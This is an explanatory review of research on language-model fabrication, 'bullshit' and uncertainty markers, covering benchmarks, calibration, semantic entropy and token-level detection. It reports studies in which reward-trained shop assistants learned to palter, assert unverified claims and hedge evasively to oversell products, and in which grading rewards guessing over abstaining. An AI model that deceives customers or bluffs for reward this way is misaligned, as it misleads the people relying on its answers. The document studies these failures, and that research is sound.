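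The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the training left the model "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it confused the model about it. Assertions increased most where the model's measured belief was low. This is encouraging for markers because it suggests that the signal remained after the wording stopped reflecting it. The confabulation account is also less convincing for these cases, because the model gave different answers about the product when asked directly.

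The reward in this experiment was a customer's satisfaction before they found out what they had bought, which encourages overselling. The experiment therefore doesn't show that all training on human ratings has this effect. Developers can reward other things, including accuracy.

Liang and colleagues also counted four types of bullshit, adapted from a taxonomy by Bergstrom and West:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent language with no substance.
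- Paltering uses true statements to mislead.
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm commitment.
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

All four types became more common in Marketplace, while the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. They also became more common in two other datasets, but each type rose by less than 10%. One was Liang and colleagues' own BullshitEval, which has 2,400 scenarios for 100 assistant roles, such as a car seller or a financial adviser. In some scenarios, the assistant is given unwelcome information about a product and a customer then asks about it. The other dataset, Political Neutrality, has prompts about political opinions, conspiracy theories and human rights. Weasel words were the most common type there, appearing in 91% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to one set of conspiracy prompts.

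On BullshitEval, chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers, increased empty rhetoric and paltering. For GPT-4o-mini, the increases were 20.9% and 11.5% respectively. Most models used fewer weasel words with it. Unverified claims rose by 16.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell for two other models. Perhaps, when a model is selling something, extra reasoning gives it more material for its pitch.

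The Bullshit Index did not change significantly with chain-of-thought prompting, but we can conclude little from this because the index was already 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, so it had almost no room to rise. The paper also prints a correlation of −0.48 beside the index of 0.952, which is inconsistent because the formula gives an index of 0.52 for that correlation.

A language model judged the answers for false claims and for the four types. The counts of the four types are probably less certain, because judging whether an answer is empty or evasive is more a matter of opinion than judging whether it says a product has a certain feature. In a check with 1,200 people, ten raters judged each of 30 answers for each type. Their agreement was slight, between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model matched the majority verdict in 70 to 90%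 of cases, and in every case where at least eight of the ten raters agreed.

### Which types would a marker catch?

The Marketplace figures show how each type changed after training and how strongly it was associated with worse purchases. A negative number in the third column means customers did worse when an answer contained that type.

| Type | Rise in frequency after training | Effect on the customer's outcome, before → after | What a low-confidence marker could do |
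|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 → −0.53 | Flag many of them |
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 → −0.89 | Miss it, since the statements are true |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | −0.15 → no clear effect | Little as another hedge, more as a score |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | No clear effect before or after | Nothing useful |

Unverified claims are the natural target for a marker. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wants a microwave oven with a quick-start button. Before the training, the assistant pointed out that its information didn't specify whether the cheapest oven had one. Afterwards, it asserted that all three ovens had the button and recommended the cheapest. If the model's confidence that the cheapest oven has the button is low or middling, a marker could flag the exact words that need checking. A marker would miss an unverified claim if the model was confident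 in it despite having no evidence.

Paltering is harder for a marker to catch. Another customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a high-efficiency filter and asked for the cheapest that had one. Two models had the filter, but the filter type of the cheapest cleaner, at $268, was unspecified. The trained assistant recommended the $268 cleaner as one that "may meet your requirement" and truthfully praised it as bagless and corded. It did not mention that the filter type was unspecified or that the $302 cleaner definitely had the right one. A confidence signal would be high for almost every statement in the pitch, and a marker could not flag the missing warning because there are no words there to colour.

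This is a serious gap, because paltering became the most harmful type after the training. The harm figures are regression estimates, so they show which types were associated with bad purchases, not whether each type caused them. Even so, much of the harm would remain if a marker caught every unverified claim in this shop. The gap should matter less when someone asks about a bridge, because the model isn't selling anything and the main danger is an invented date.

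Weasel words cause a different problem, since they already look like markers. "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases" contains several hedges but doesn't indicate how likely the product is to work. The trained model gave a similar answer to a customer looking for a television with HDR. It said that two of the three sets were "likely" to have HDR and that it was unclear whether the third did. The information it had been given did not specify HDR for any of them, so it had no basis for the difference in wording.

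Readers would overlook an extra "possibly" among such words. A score might do better, since similar scores for all three televisions would show that the model had no good reason to favour two of them. Before the training, the assistant hedged more usefully by writing that it was not certain whether the set it recommended had HDR and suggesting a check of the product description.

The evaluation could give a bad score to a model that used "might" and "could" only when it was unsure, because the instructions to the judging model list both as typical weasel words. People disagreed about weasel words more than about any other type of bullshit, which suggests that readers would also find it hard to tell an honest hedge from an evasive one by the wording alone.

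An uncertainty marker can't help with empty rhetoric. One assistant described a car as combining "style, charm, and adventure". Each of these words may have a low token probability because the model could have chosen many other flattering words, but the phrase makes no factual claim for the model to be unsure about.

### Does a marker make the speaker care?

Even for unverified claims, a marker might warn the reader without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose software measures the model's confidence and colours "1961" yellow. The model has still written exactly what it would have written without the software. Similarly, if a companion whispers "he's guessing" to a visitor while a guide talks, the guide is still bullshitting, even though the visitor is better informed.

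DeVilling argues that even a perfectly calibrated model misleads its users if every reply reads "The answer is X". DeVilling wants models to state answers plainly above 90% confidence, qualify them between 60% and 90%, and express uncertainty openly below 60%.

There would be a good case that a model that did this reliably was not bullshitting. DeVilling defines a statement as bullshit when the force of the assertion depends on the impression it will make rather than on the evidence, so the definition would not apply once the force depends on the evidence. Fisher's definition would not apply either, provided that the model takes its reading before it makes the claim and uses that reading. A score that arrives ten generations later would be too late to meet this condition, although it might still help the reader.

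Building in a reliable marker changes a model's design, which matters if indifference to the truth means that the design takes no account of it, as Hicks and colleagues also argue. Someone could object that the model still doesn't care about the truth and has merely learned another way to sound trustworthy. But a talking thermometer doesn't care about the temperature either, and nobody would call its announcements bullshit, so the absence of an attitude isn't enough to make something a bullshitter.

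In either case, the defence works only if the marker depends on the signal. A model that writes "possibly" because raters like a modest tone is using a weasel word, even if the sentence is identical to an honest hedge.

With a yellow highlight, it also matters whether the speaker is the model or the whole product. The model is as indifferent to the truth as before, but the product, including its software and display, does adjust what it shows the reader according to the evidence. The product is the relevant speaker for someone deciding whether to print "1961" in a leaflet.

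Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, explains why this connection to evidence is valuable. Suppose a friend always lies about his sleep by understating it. If he claims three hours, you can infer that he slept longer, because you know how his lies relate to the truth. But if he is bullshitting and has no idea how long he slept, you can infer nothing from his claim. Landes thinks we can still learn from bullshit, but only if it prompts us to investigate something we can check ourselves.

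A reliable marker would let the reader make some of that inference again. If dates with a certain marker are right 30% of the time, a reader who knows this can tell that "1961" with that marker is probably wrong before looking it up. That is especially useful when checking is impractical.

But the defence covers only the claims a model makes. The vacuum-cleaner assistant could match its confidence to the evidence in every sentence and still fail to mention the filter. To discourage such omissions, Liang and colleagues propose changing the feedback. Their method simulates what happens after the conversation, such as the customer getting home with the wrong vacuum cleaner, before anyone rates the answer. They report that this greatly reduces the misalignment that ordinary feedback produces.

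## Why models guess and what an imperfect signal costs

The shop assistant in the Marketplace experiment learned to bluff because its training rewarded it for satisfying customers. Ordinary tests of knowledge can encourage models to bluff outside sales settings too.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

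They blame the persistence of such answers on the way developers grade models. In most tests, a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with a chance *c* of being right therefore scores *c* points on average, which is better than abstaining whenever *c* is above zero. For the obscure bridge, *c* was 0.12. A hundred guesses like that would score about 12 points and produce about 88 false dates.

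Suppose two models can each reliably recall 60 out of 100 dates. The first answers "I don't know" for the remaining 40. The second guesses all 40 and gets about five right, so it scores about 65 points to the first model's 60, despite giving about 35 wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale. Its guidelines suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than giving a fair answer that contains a fabrication. They argue that adding a few specialised tests for fabrication won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

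Their remedy is to tell the model in each question to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would match a threshold of two-thirds.) A model that is 90% confident gains 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average by answering. One that is 60% confident loses 0.6 points, and at 75% it makes no difference. With this penalty, the model that guessed 40 dates would score 65 − 3 × 35 = −40, while the honest model would still have 60.

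Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties like this and told candidates about them. Kalai and colleagues think it is important to state the penalty, because otherwise a model's level of caution will suit some tests and not others. A single model can do best at every threshold if the question states the threshold.

This argument is about what would maximise a test score. How much real fabrication it explains depends on how closely developers train and select their models by such scores, and we can't determine that from the argument itself.

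The incentive also affects some markers more than others. Separate software can add a yellow background to "1961" without changing the answer, so a right answer still scores 1. If the model hedges in its own words, a strict grader may give the answer no credit.

### Why good prediction leads to some fabrication

Grading can only explain why fabrication survives post-training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a reason why models fabricate before post-training, even if the training text contains no errors.

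Their result is about arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule. One of their examples is a sentence about someone eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A calibrated model must fabricate such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. "Calibrated" here applies to pieces of information rather than to tokens. Information the model generates with a given probability should make up about that share of real text.

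The number of facts that appear only once in the training data can be used to estimate how often future text will contain facts that are new to the model. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the facts in the training data appear only once, about 20% of the facts in future text will be new to the model. A good predictor has to reserve about that much probability for facts it has never seen. But it has no way to separate the true unseen statements from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them. When the model generates text, most of the reserved probability therefore goes to falsehoods.

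Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They compare a model's error rate in writing with its error rate in sorting a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones. The model sorts by calling a statement valid if it assigns that statement a probability above a fixed cut-off. Its error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, less some correction terms that are usually small. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training data, the model can't tell the right date from wrong ones, so it can't reliably write the right date.

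A marker could still work, because detecting that the model is guessing is easier than picking the true birthday out of 365 dates. In the idealised setting of the proof, a model could be certain of every birthday it has seen and give each date a probability of 1/365 for everyone else. It would fabricate at the rate the theorem requires, yet the probability of each answer would separate facts from fabrications almost perfectly. Kalai and Vempala likewise see no conflict between their result and studies in which a model's probabilities or internals reveal its fabrications.

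The theorem also does not explain invented references, which are among the most notorious fabrications. Most books and articles are mentioned many times online, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent them. These fabrications need another explanation, such as a model's limited capacity to store what it has read. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound weakens as the training corpus grows, and guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. An extra assumption about the probabilities of facts removes this problem.

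The theorem also does not make fabrication inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that uses a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would never fabricate, but it would predict ordinary text very badly. Post-training can move a model partway towards such a system, but makes its calibration somewhat worse.

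### Good averages, weak separation

If a model could tell its guesses from its knowledge, it could withhold the guesses without withholding anything it knows. Yona and colleagues suspect that models may never make this distinction perfectly, and call the shortfall a discriminative gap. Good calibration can hide the gap because it compares confidence with accuracy only on average.

Most of the published AUROC values collected for separating right answers from wrong ones on realistic factual questions were between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when it wrote biographies.

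To show the consequences of such values, Yona and colleagues ran a simulation without a real model. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, a quarter of them wrong, and gave each a confidence score. Right answers tended to get high scores and wrong ones low scores, but with a lot of overlap. They then rescaled the scores until calibration was nearly perfect. The AUROC was 0.71. They withheld every answer that scored below a threshold and raised the threshold until wrong answers had fallen from 25% of all questions to 5%.

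By the time wrong answers had fallen to 5% of all questions, the system had also discarded 52% of its right answers. For every 1,000 questions, it originally gave 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones. Afterwards, it gave 360 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and left 590 questions unanswered. About 12% of the answers it still gave were therefore wrong.

With an AUROC of 0.85, the same reduction in errors means losing about 28% of the right answers. The loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC is 0.95 or more, which Yona and colleagues say is far above that of any method reported for questions that demand a lot of knowledge.

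These figures depend on the shape of the simulated scores as well as on the AUROC. A signal that identifies 42% of errors with certainty but doesn't separate the rest from right answers also has an AUROC of 0.71. It could cut errors from 25% to 14.5% without losing any right answers, but getting down to 5% would lose about two-thirds of them. Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the whole curve of errors against right answers kept, because a single AUROC can hide such differences.

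### What a flag does to a thousand answers

Marking uncertain answers instead of withholding them avoids losing the right ones. Yona and colleagues base their case for faithful uncertainty on this. Under faithful uncertainty, the model's wording matches its confidence. But readers still have to decide what to do with right answers that carry a warning.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 250 of them wrong, and a flag marks 70% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. Treated as a two-level score, this flag has an AUROC of 0.70, at the bottom of the published range. Now suppose a better model with the same flag makes only 50 errors in 1,000 answers.

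| | 250 of 1,000 answers wrong | 50 of 1,000 answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers marked | 175 | 35 |
| Right answers marked | 225 | 285 |
| All marked answers | 400 | 320 |
| Share of marked answers that are wrong | 44% | 11% |
| Share of unmarked answers that are wrong | 12.5% | 2.2% |

With the weaker model, a marked answer is nearly as likely to be wrong as right, which is useful to know, but one in eight unmarked answers is also wrong. With the same flag on the better model, eight out of nine marks are false alarms.

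This is because the flag marks wrong answers about 2.3 times (70/30) as often as right ones, so a mark multiplies the odds of an error by 2.3, whatever they were before. Odds of 1 to 3 (25%) become 2.3 to 3 (44%), while odds of 1 to 19 (5%) become only 2.3 to 19 (11%).

Someone who checks every marked answer still saves work. With the weaker model, they find one error per 2.3 answers checked, compared with one per four if they check at random. With the better model, they find one in about nine instead of one in twenty. But a reader may soon stop checking if eight of every nine warnings turn out to be groundless.

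A developer could raise the threshold as the model improves. With the same signal, this would reduce false alarms but leave more errors unmarked. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the flag catches 35 of them. For half of the flagged answers to be wrong, the flag could mark no more than 35 of the 950 right answers, or under 4%, which would require a much better signal.

The assumption that the flag would keep catching 70% of errors may also be too optimistic. If developers mainly remove the errors where a model was plainly guessing, a larger share of the remaining errors will be confident ones, which a flag based on the model's uncertainty will miss.

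The share of wrong answers also varies with what people ask. The same model may get a quarter of its dates wrong for obscure bridges and almost none for capital cities. The same flag could therefore be useful to a local historian and a nuisance to a schoolchild, so a developer who publishes one figure for how often flagged claims are wrong will mislead both.

### Could a better instrument close the gap?

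Published AUROC values show what current methods achieve, which may not be the most a method could extract from a model. Yona and colleagues discuss an opposing view, that training encourages models to represent what is true and the main limit is researchers' still-crude methods for reading those representations. On this view, researchers should keep looking for better probes instead of accepting the gap.

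Yona and colleagues reply that this search is worthwhile and may ease the trade-off, but that it relies on the strong assumption that a representation of truth covers the whole long tail of rarely mentioned facts. They doubt this, partly because probes trained on one set of statements often work poorly on others, and partly because models make some errors with high confidence. They also cite an experiment in which training a model to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules did not make it confess to fabrications. They infer that a model can't report errors it doesn't represent internally.

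The last inference seems too quick, since a model might represent an error and still fail to report it because its training rewarded a different sort of confession. But the reply is convincing for false claims that a model has learned from its training text, because even a better probe can't detect information that the model doesn't contain.

Fabrication is a more promising target because detecting it requires only some trace of whether the model has learned the particular fact, not a general representation of truth. That trace was perfectly clear in the idealised model of birthdays. Real models learn some facts only partially and mix up others, so how much of the trace survives in them is an empirical question.

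### How current models trade answers for silence

*KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models know about people, places and other entities, shows the effect of abstaining. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama declined to answer about 31% of the time and fabricated descriptions of 30.0% of the entities, while Gemma declined less than 3% of the time and fabricated 58.7%. Three other models declined about half of the questions or more, which the paper considers too cautious to be useful.

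*SimpleQA Verified* (September 2025) tested leading models on short factual questions that they had to answer from memory. Yona and colleagues plotted the results and found that most models answered almost everything and made many errors. A few made fewer errors by declining often, but they also gave fewer right answers. No model combined high accuracy with few errors. With search tools, performance on the same questions was nearly perfect, so the trade-off matters most when a model can't look something up. Kalai and colleagues note that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

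The most recent results come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis that also has models answer from memory. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines the score as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. This amounts to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a threshold of *t* = 0.5. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces the instructions, which don't state that threshold and tell the model only that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

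The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points. It got 54% of the questions right and about 41% wrong, and almost never declined to answer.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, gives very different results. The percentages of wrong and withheld answers below are calculated from its published scores and rounded.

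| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025, original questions) | 54% | 41% | 5% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026, v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026, v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score. Which is better depends on how much harm an error does. Per hundred questions, Fable gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, which corresponds to a threshold *t* of roughly 0.35. With the three-point penalty for *t* = 0.75, Carbon would score in the mid-40s and Fable about 2, assuming neither changed its behaviour when told of the penalty.

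The "hallucination rate" in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't get right, so a model can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. In the September 2026 results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. In October, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%, but its absence from the top three scores implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

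Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon, right answers rose by about 5 percentage points and wrong answers fell by about 36. The comparison is rough because v1.1 of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy. Even so, it fits poorly with Yona and colleagues' view that most progress has come from models learning more facts rather than recognising what they don't know.

Carbon's discrimination can't be calculated from the benchmark alone, because the benchmark doesn't measure how many questions Carbon would have got right if it had been made to answer them all. If the figure is 68%, like Fable's accuracy, then declining removed about 86% of Carbon's errors and about 14% of its right answers. Treated as a two-level flag, that gives an AUROC of 0.86, slightly above the published range. If the figure is 80%, declining removed 77% of its errors and 27% of its right answers, and the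 AUROC is an unremarkable 0.75.

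## Reading uncertainty from the output

Software can estimate a model's uncertainty without looking inside the model. It can read the probability that the model computes for every token it writes, ask the same question several times and compare the answers, or scan the reasoning that some models write before they answer.

### What a low token probability means

A low token probability can reflect doubt about a fact or just a choice of wording. In "The bridge originally opened in 1961", the optional "originally" and the guessed "1961" might each have a probability of 0.12, so a reader couldn't tell from the probability alone which one reflects doubt about a fact.

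Many methods instead score the whole answer by averaging the natural logarithms of its token probabilities. In an invented example, the five tokens of "It opened in 1961." (counting the full stop) have probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 0.12 and 0.99. The average logarithm is −0.46, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.63. If the model then adds ten tokens about the river, each with a probability of 0.98, the typical probability rises to 0.85, although the date is as doubtful as before.

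In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested this average on three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They told the models to answer as briefly as possible, which limits the dilution. The AUROC was 0.77 to 0.81 on trivia questions and 0.64 to 0.76 on mathematics. It was only 0.55 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. This may be because the models learned the misconceptions from their training text and so repeat them with high probability.

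### What post-training does to the probabilities

Base models, which have not had post-training, tend to be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI reported in 2024 that post-training damages this calibration even when it improves accuracy.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tests models on 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. It uses the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gaps between each band's average confidence and its share of right answers. The error rose from 1.7 to 26.4 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 1.8 to 26.2 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, mostly because the models had become overconfident.

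The errors also changed after post-training. Each base model made between 38 and 104 high-confidence errors, less than 0.5% of the questions. When a base model got an unfamiliar name wrong, it usually gave its answer a low probability. Post-trained models often gave fabricated answers a probability of 0.95 or more.

This is a bigger problem for a marker than the calibration figures alone suggest. A developer can rescale confidence that is too high across the board, but if wrong answers move into the same top band as right ones, only small differences within that band distinguish them. The base model's probabilities did reflect its ignorance, and post-training removed that signal from them, so these errors differ from those of a model that learned a wrong date from the web. The signal may survive in the model's internal activations, where a probe could look for it.

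The chat format may be partly to blame for post-trained models' overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that researchers had tested these models only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from that of the training. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a post-trained model is significantly more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer presented as the user's. If so, a system that asks a model "how sure are you?" about its last reply is using one of the worst framings for getting a calibrated answer.

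Developers can recover some of the calibration lost in post-training by blending the post-trained model's weights with those of its base model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that some blends were both more accurate and better calibrated than the post-trained model.

### Asking the same question ten times

Token probabilities confuse wording with fact because they belong to words. Semantic entropy is a way to measure uncertainty over meanings instead. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published a well-known version in *Nature* in 2024. It takes three steps:

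1. Ask the model the same question several times, with a decoder that draws tokens at random. (A decoder that always took the most probable token would normally produce the same answer every time.)
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Usually a second model does this, by judging whether two answers imply each other.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, *H* = −Σ *q*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ, where *q*ᵢ is the share of the answers in group *i*.

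Suppose ten answers about the obscure bridge give 1961 four times, 1958 three times, 1964 twice and 1957 once. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so

*H* = 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.28

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. If all ten dates had been different, *H* would have been ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

Now suppose the model words its answer in ten different ways, such as "It opened in 1961" and "The opening was in 1961", but always gives the same year. All ten answers fall into one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 is 0, the entropy is 0. If we had counted each wording as a separate answer, the entropy would have been 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. Grouping removes the uncertainty about wording that made "originally" look as suspicious as "1961".

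However, semantic entropy measures how consistent a model's answers are, so it doesn't detect mistakes the model has learned well. If the model gives the same wrong year ten times, there is only one group and the entropy is 0, just as when the year is right.

Consistency can still be a good guide to accuracy, at least in base models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that base models are well calibrated over the meanings of sampled answers to open questions, without being trained for it. If such a model gives a particular year in 40% of its samples, that year should be right about 40% of the time. According to the paper's theory, this calibration arises whenever the model can easily predict, before it starts to write, how its answers would divide among the possible meanings. In the experiments, post-training with reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning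 each broke the calibration. The theory explains the effect of chain-of-thought well, since a model that has to work out an answer can't easily predict which answer it will reach.

Semantic entropy detects errors much better on some tasks than on others. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.74 over 21 combinations of reasoning model and question set, using ten samples per question. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) reproduces another group's figures of 0.78 for questions in a conversation about a passage, 0.55 for stand-alone questions about passages and 0.47, slightly below chance, for summaries of news articles. A likely reason for the last figure is that two accurate summaries can select different points from an article, and so count as different meanings although neither contains an error.

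Repeated sampling is also too slow to mark text as it appears, especially with reasoning models, which can use thousands of tokens per run. Running the samples in parallel reduces the delay but costs just as much.

A system could instead stop just before the date and sample only the next few tokens after "It opened in". This would take much less computation for a single claim, but the software would have to detect that a date was coming. The text would also pause briefly at every name and number, though a voice assistant could fill the pause with "um".

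### The first token of a fabrication

If software has to read the signal while the model writes, it matters where in the text the signal is strongest. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) studied this with RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked every passage that contradicted the source document or had no support in it. Snel and Oh recomputed the next-token distributions for responses from four models released in 2023, with 1,395 to 1,953 marked passages per model. The median marked passage was six to eight tokens long.

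At the first token of a marked passage, entropy separated fabricated tokens from sound ones with an AUROC close to 0.8. At later tokens in the same passage, every measure tested did only slightly better than chance.

A token's probability measures how well it fits the text before it, including any fabrication in that text. Suppose a model has no information about a bridge's designer and writes "designed by Harold Finch, who trained in Leeds". Many first names could have followed "designed by", so the distribution at "Harold" is flat. Once "Harold" is in the text, the model is continuing a sentence about a man called Harold, and the later words only have to fit the words before them.

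A marker that coloured each token by its own entropy would therefore highlight "Harold" and leave most of the invented claim unmarked. The marker should probably switch on at the first doubtful token and stay on until the claim ends. Even that is unreliable for a single answer, since Snel and Oh found the strength of the first-token signal varied widely between responses. RAGTruth also tests whether a model is faithful to a document it was given. The signal may differ for dates recalled from memory, although the results in *The First Token Knows* suggest that the first token is informative there too.

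*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) found that fabricated words tend to occur in runs. In the RAGTruth dataset, a word is fabricated 90.2% of the time when the previous word is fabricated, and 0.6% of the time when it isn't. Itkin trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries information along, to label each word using its neighbours as context. It reached an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.730 for a simple classifier that judged each word separately.

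This is good evidence for treating a fabrication as a span, but weaker evidence about uncertainty, because Itkin's detector doesn't use the generating model's probabilities. It compares the text with the source document, checks for contradictions and uses a small outside model to measure how surprising each word is. Most of its performance comes from the comparison with the source, since text features alone scored 0.832 in a run where all the features together scored 0.845.

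Highlighting exactly the fabricated words also remains hard. Only 5.6% of the words in RAGTruth are fabricated, and the detector's F1 score was about 0.24, where a perfect detector scores 1. F1 combines the share of flagged words that are fabricated with the share of fabricated words that are flagged.

### One token that settles the answer

A single token can also commit the model to a conclusion it reaches several sentences later. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues examined this in GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). At each token position in one written answer, they tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, let the model finish the text 30 times from each, and recorded the final answers.

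One question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most common final answer among the continuations was the correct one, Robin Tunney, although the model was far from certain. At token 34 it wrote "Mia", the first name of Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. From then on, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Confidence in the final answer rose from about 40% at the start of the text to about 100% at the end.

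So a reading at "Mia" would have shown real doubt, but one at the end of the text would have shown high confidence in the wrong answer. A marker is more useful if it measures uncertainty where a fact first appears, because the model is mostly copying when it repeats the fact in its conclusion.

Bigelow and colleagues found at least one such abrupt change in 32% of the texts from that question set, 43% of those from a general knowledge test and 63% of those from a task of joining the last letters of four names. They found none in a simple coin-flipping task. Some of the decisive tokens did not state facts. In one arithmetic problem, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket at a certain point and $504 if it wrote "by" instead, so a reader shown the entropy at that point would not learn which number to check.

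They also compare language models with human speakers. Someone who means to say "hotel" and says "hole" by mistake won't usually change the story to fit, but a language model might. The person has some plan to compare the slip with, and such corrections, like other disfluencies, rarely appear in the edited text that models are trained on.

The analysis took about a million tokens per text, so it suits research but not a live marker. It was also noisy. If half of 30 continuations end in one answer, the standard error of that share is about 9 percentage points, so a modest swing between neighbouring tokens may be chance. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two 8-billion-parameter models with 200 continuations, which reduces the standard error to about 3.5 points. Most of the apparent fluctuation disappeared and long stretches of text hardly affected the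 outcome, but the sharp forks remained. Pooling neighbouring positions between forks made it possible to find the forks with roughly a quarter of the sampling, which is still far too much for live use in a chat.

### When the context supplies the wrong answer

In the cases so far, the uncertainty was present in at least one token. It can disappear entirely when the model reads a false statement before answering. Zhou and colleagues took 3,000 questions from two sets with supporting passages and had another model rewrite the passages to point to a plausible wrong answer. Three models then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the misleading one.

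Correct passages made the models more accurate and more confident. In all three models, measured uncertainty also fell on questions that the model mostly got right from memory but mostly got wrong after reading the misleading passage, even though the passage conflicted with its memory.

The uncertainty measure itself deserves some suspicion. It uses the raw scores that the model computes before softmax turns them into probabilities. For the *K* highest scores *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, it is

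EU = *K* / Σ(*a*ᵢ + 1)

so higher scores count as more evidence and give lower uncertainty. With scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, EU is 4/14, or 0.29. Adding 10 to every score reduces it to 4/54, or 0.07, yet softmax gives exactly the same probabilities in both cases. It isn't obvious that the overall height of the scores means anything. A combined measure that uses this quantity also discriminated worse than the plain average of log-probabilities in seven of the nine comparisons that Zhou and colleagues report.

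But the main conclusion doesn't depend only on that formula. With misleading passages, the share of right answers among the 15 attempts was near zero for many questions. If a passage suggests one wrong answer and the model keeps repeating it, semantic entropy will also be low.

This matters for assistants that search the web. If the first page they find gives 1961 for the obscure bridge, the model will probably copy that date and assign it a high probability, whatever it would have said from memory. The model has a source, so this isn't strictly fabrication, and a link to that source would help the reader more than a confidence score.

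### Reading probabilities as a series

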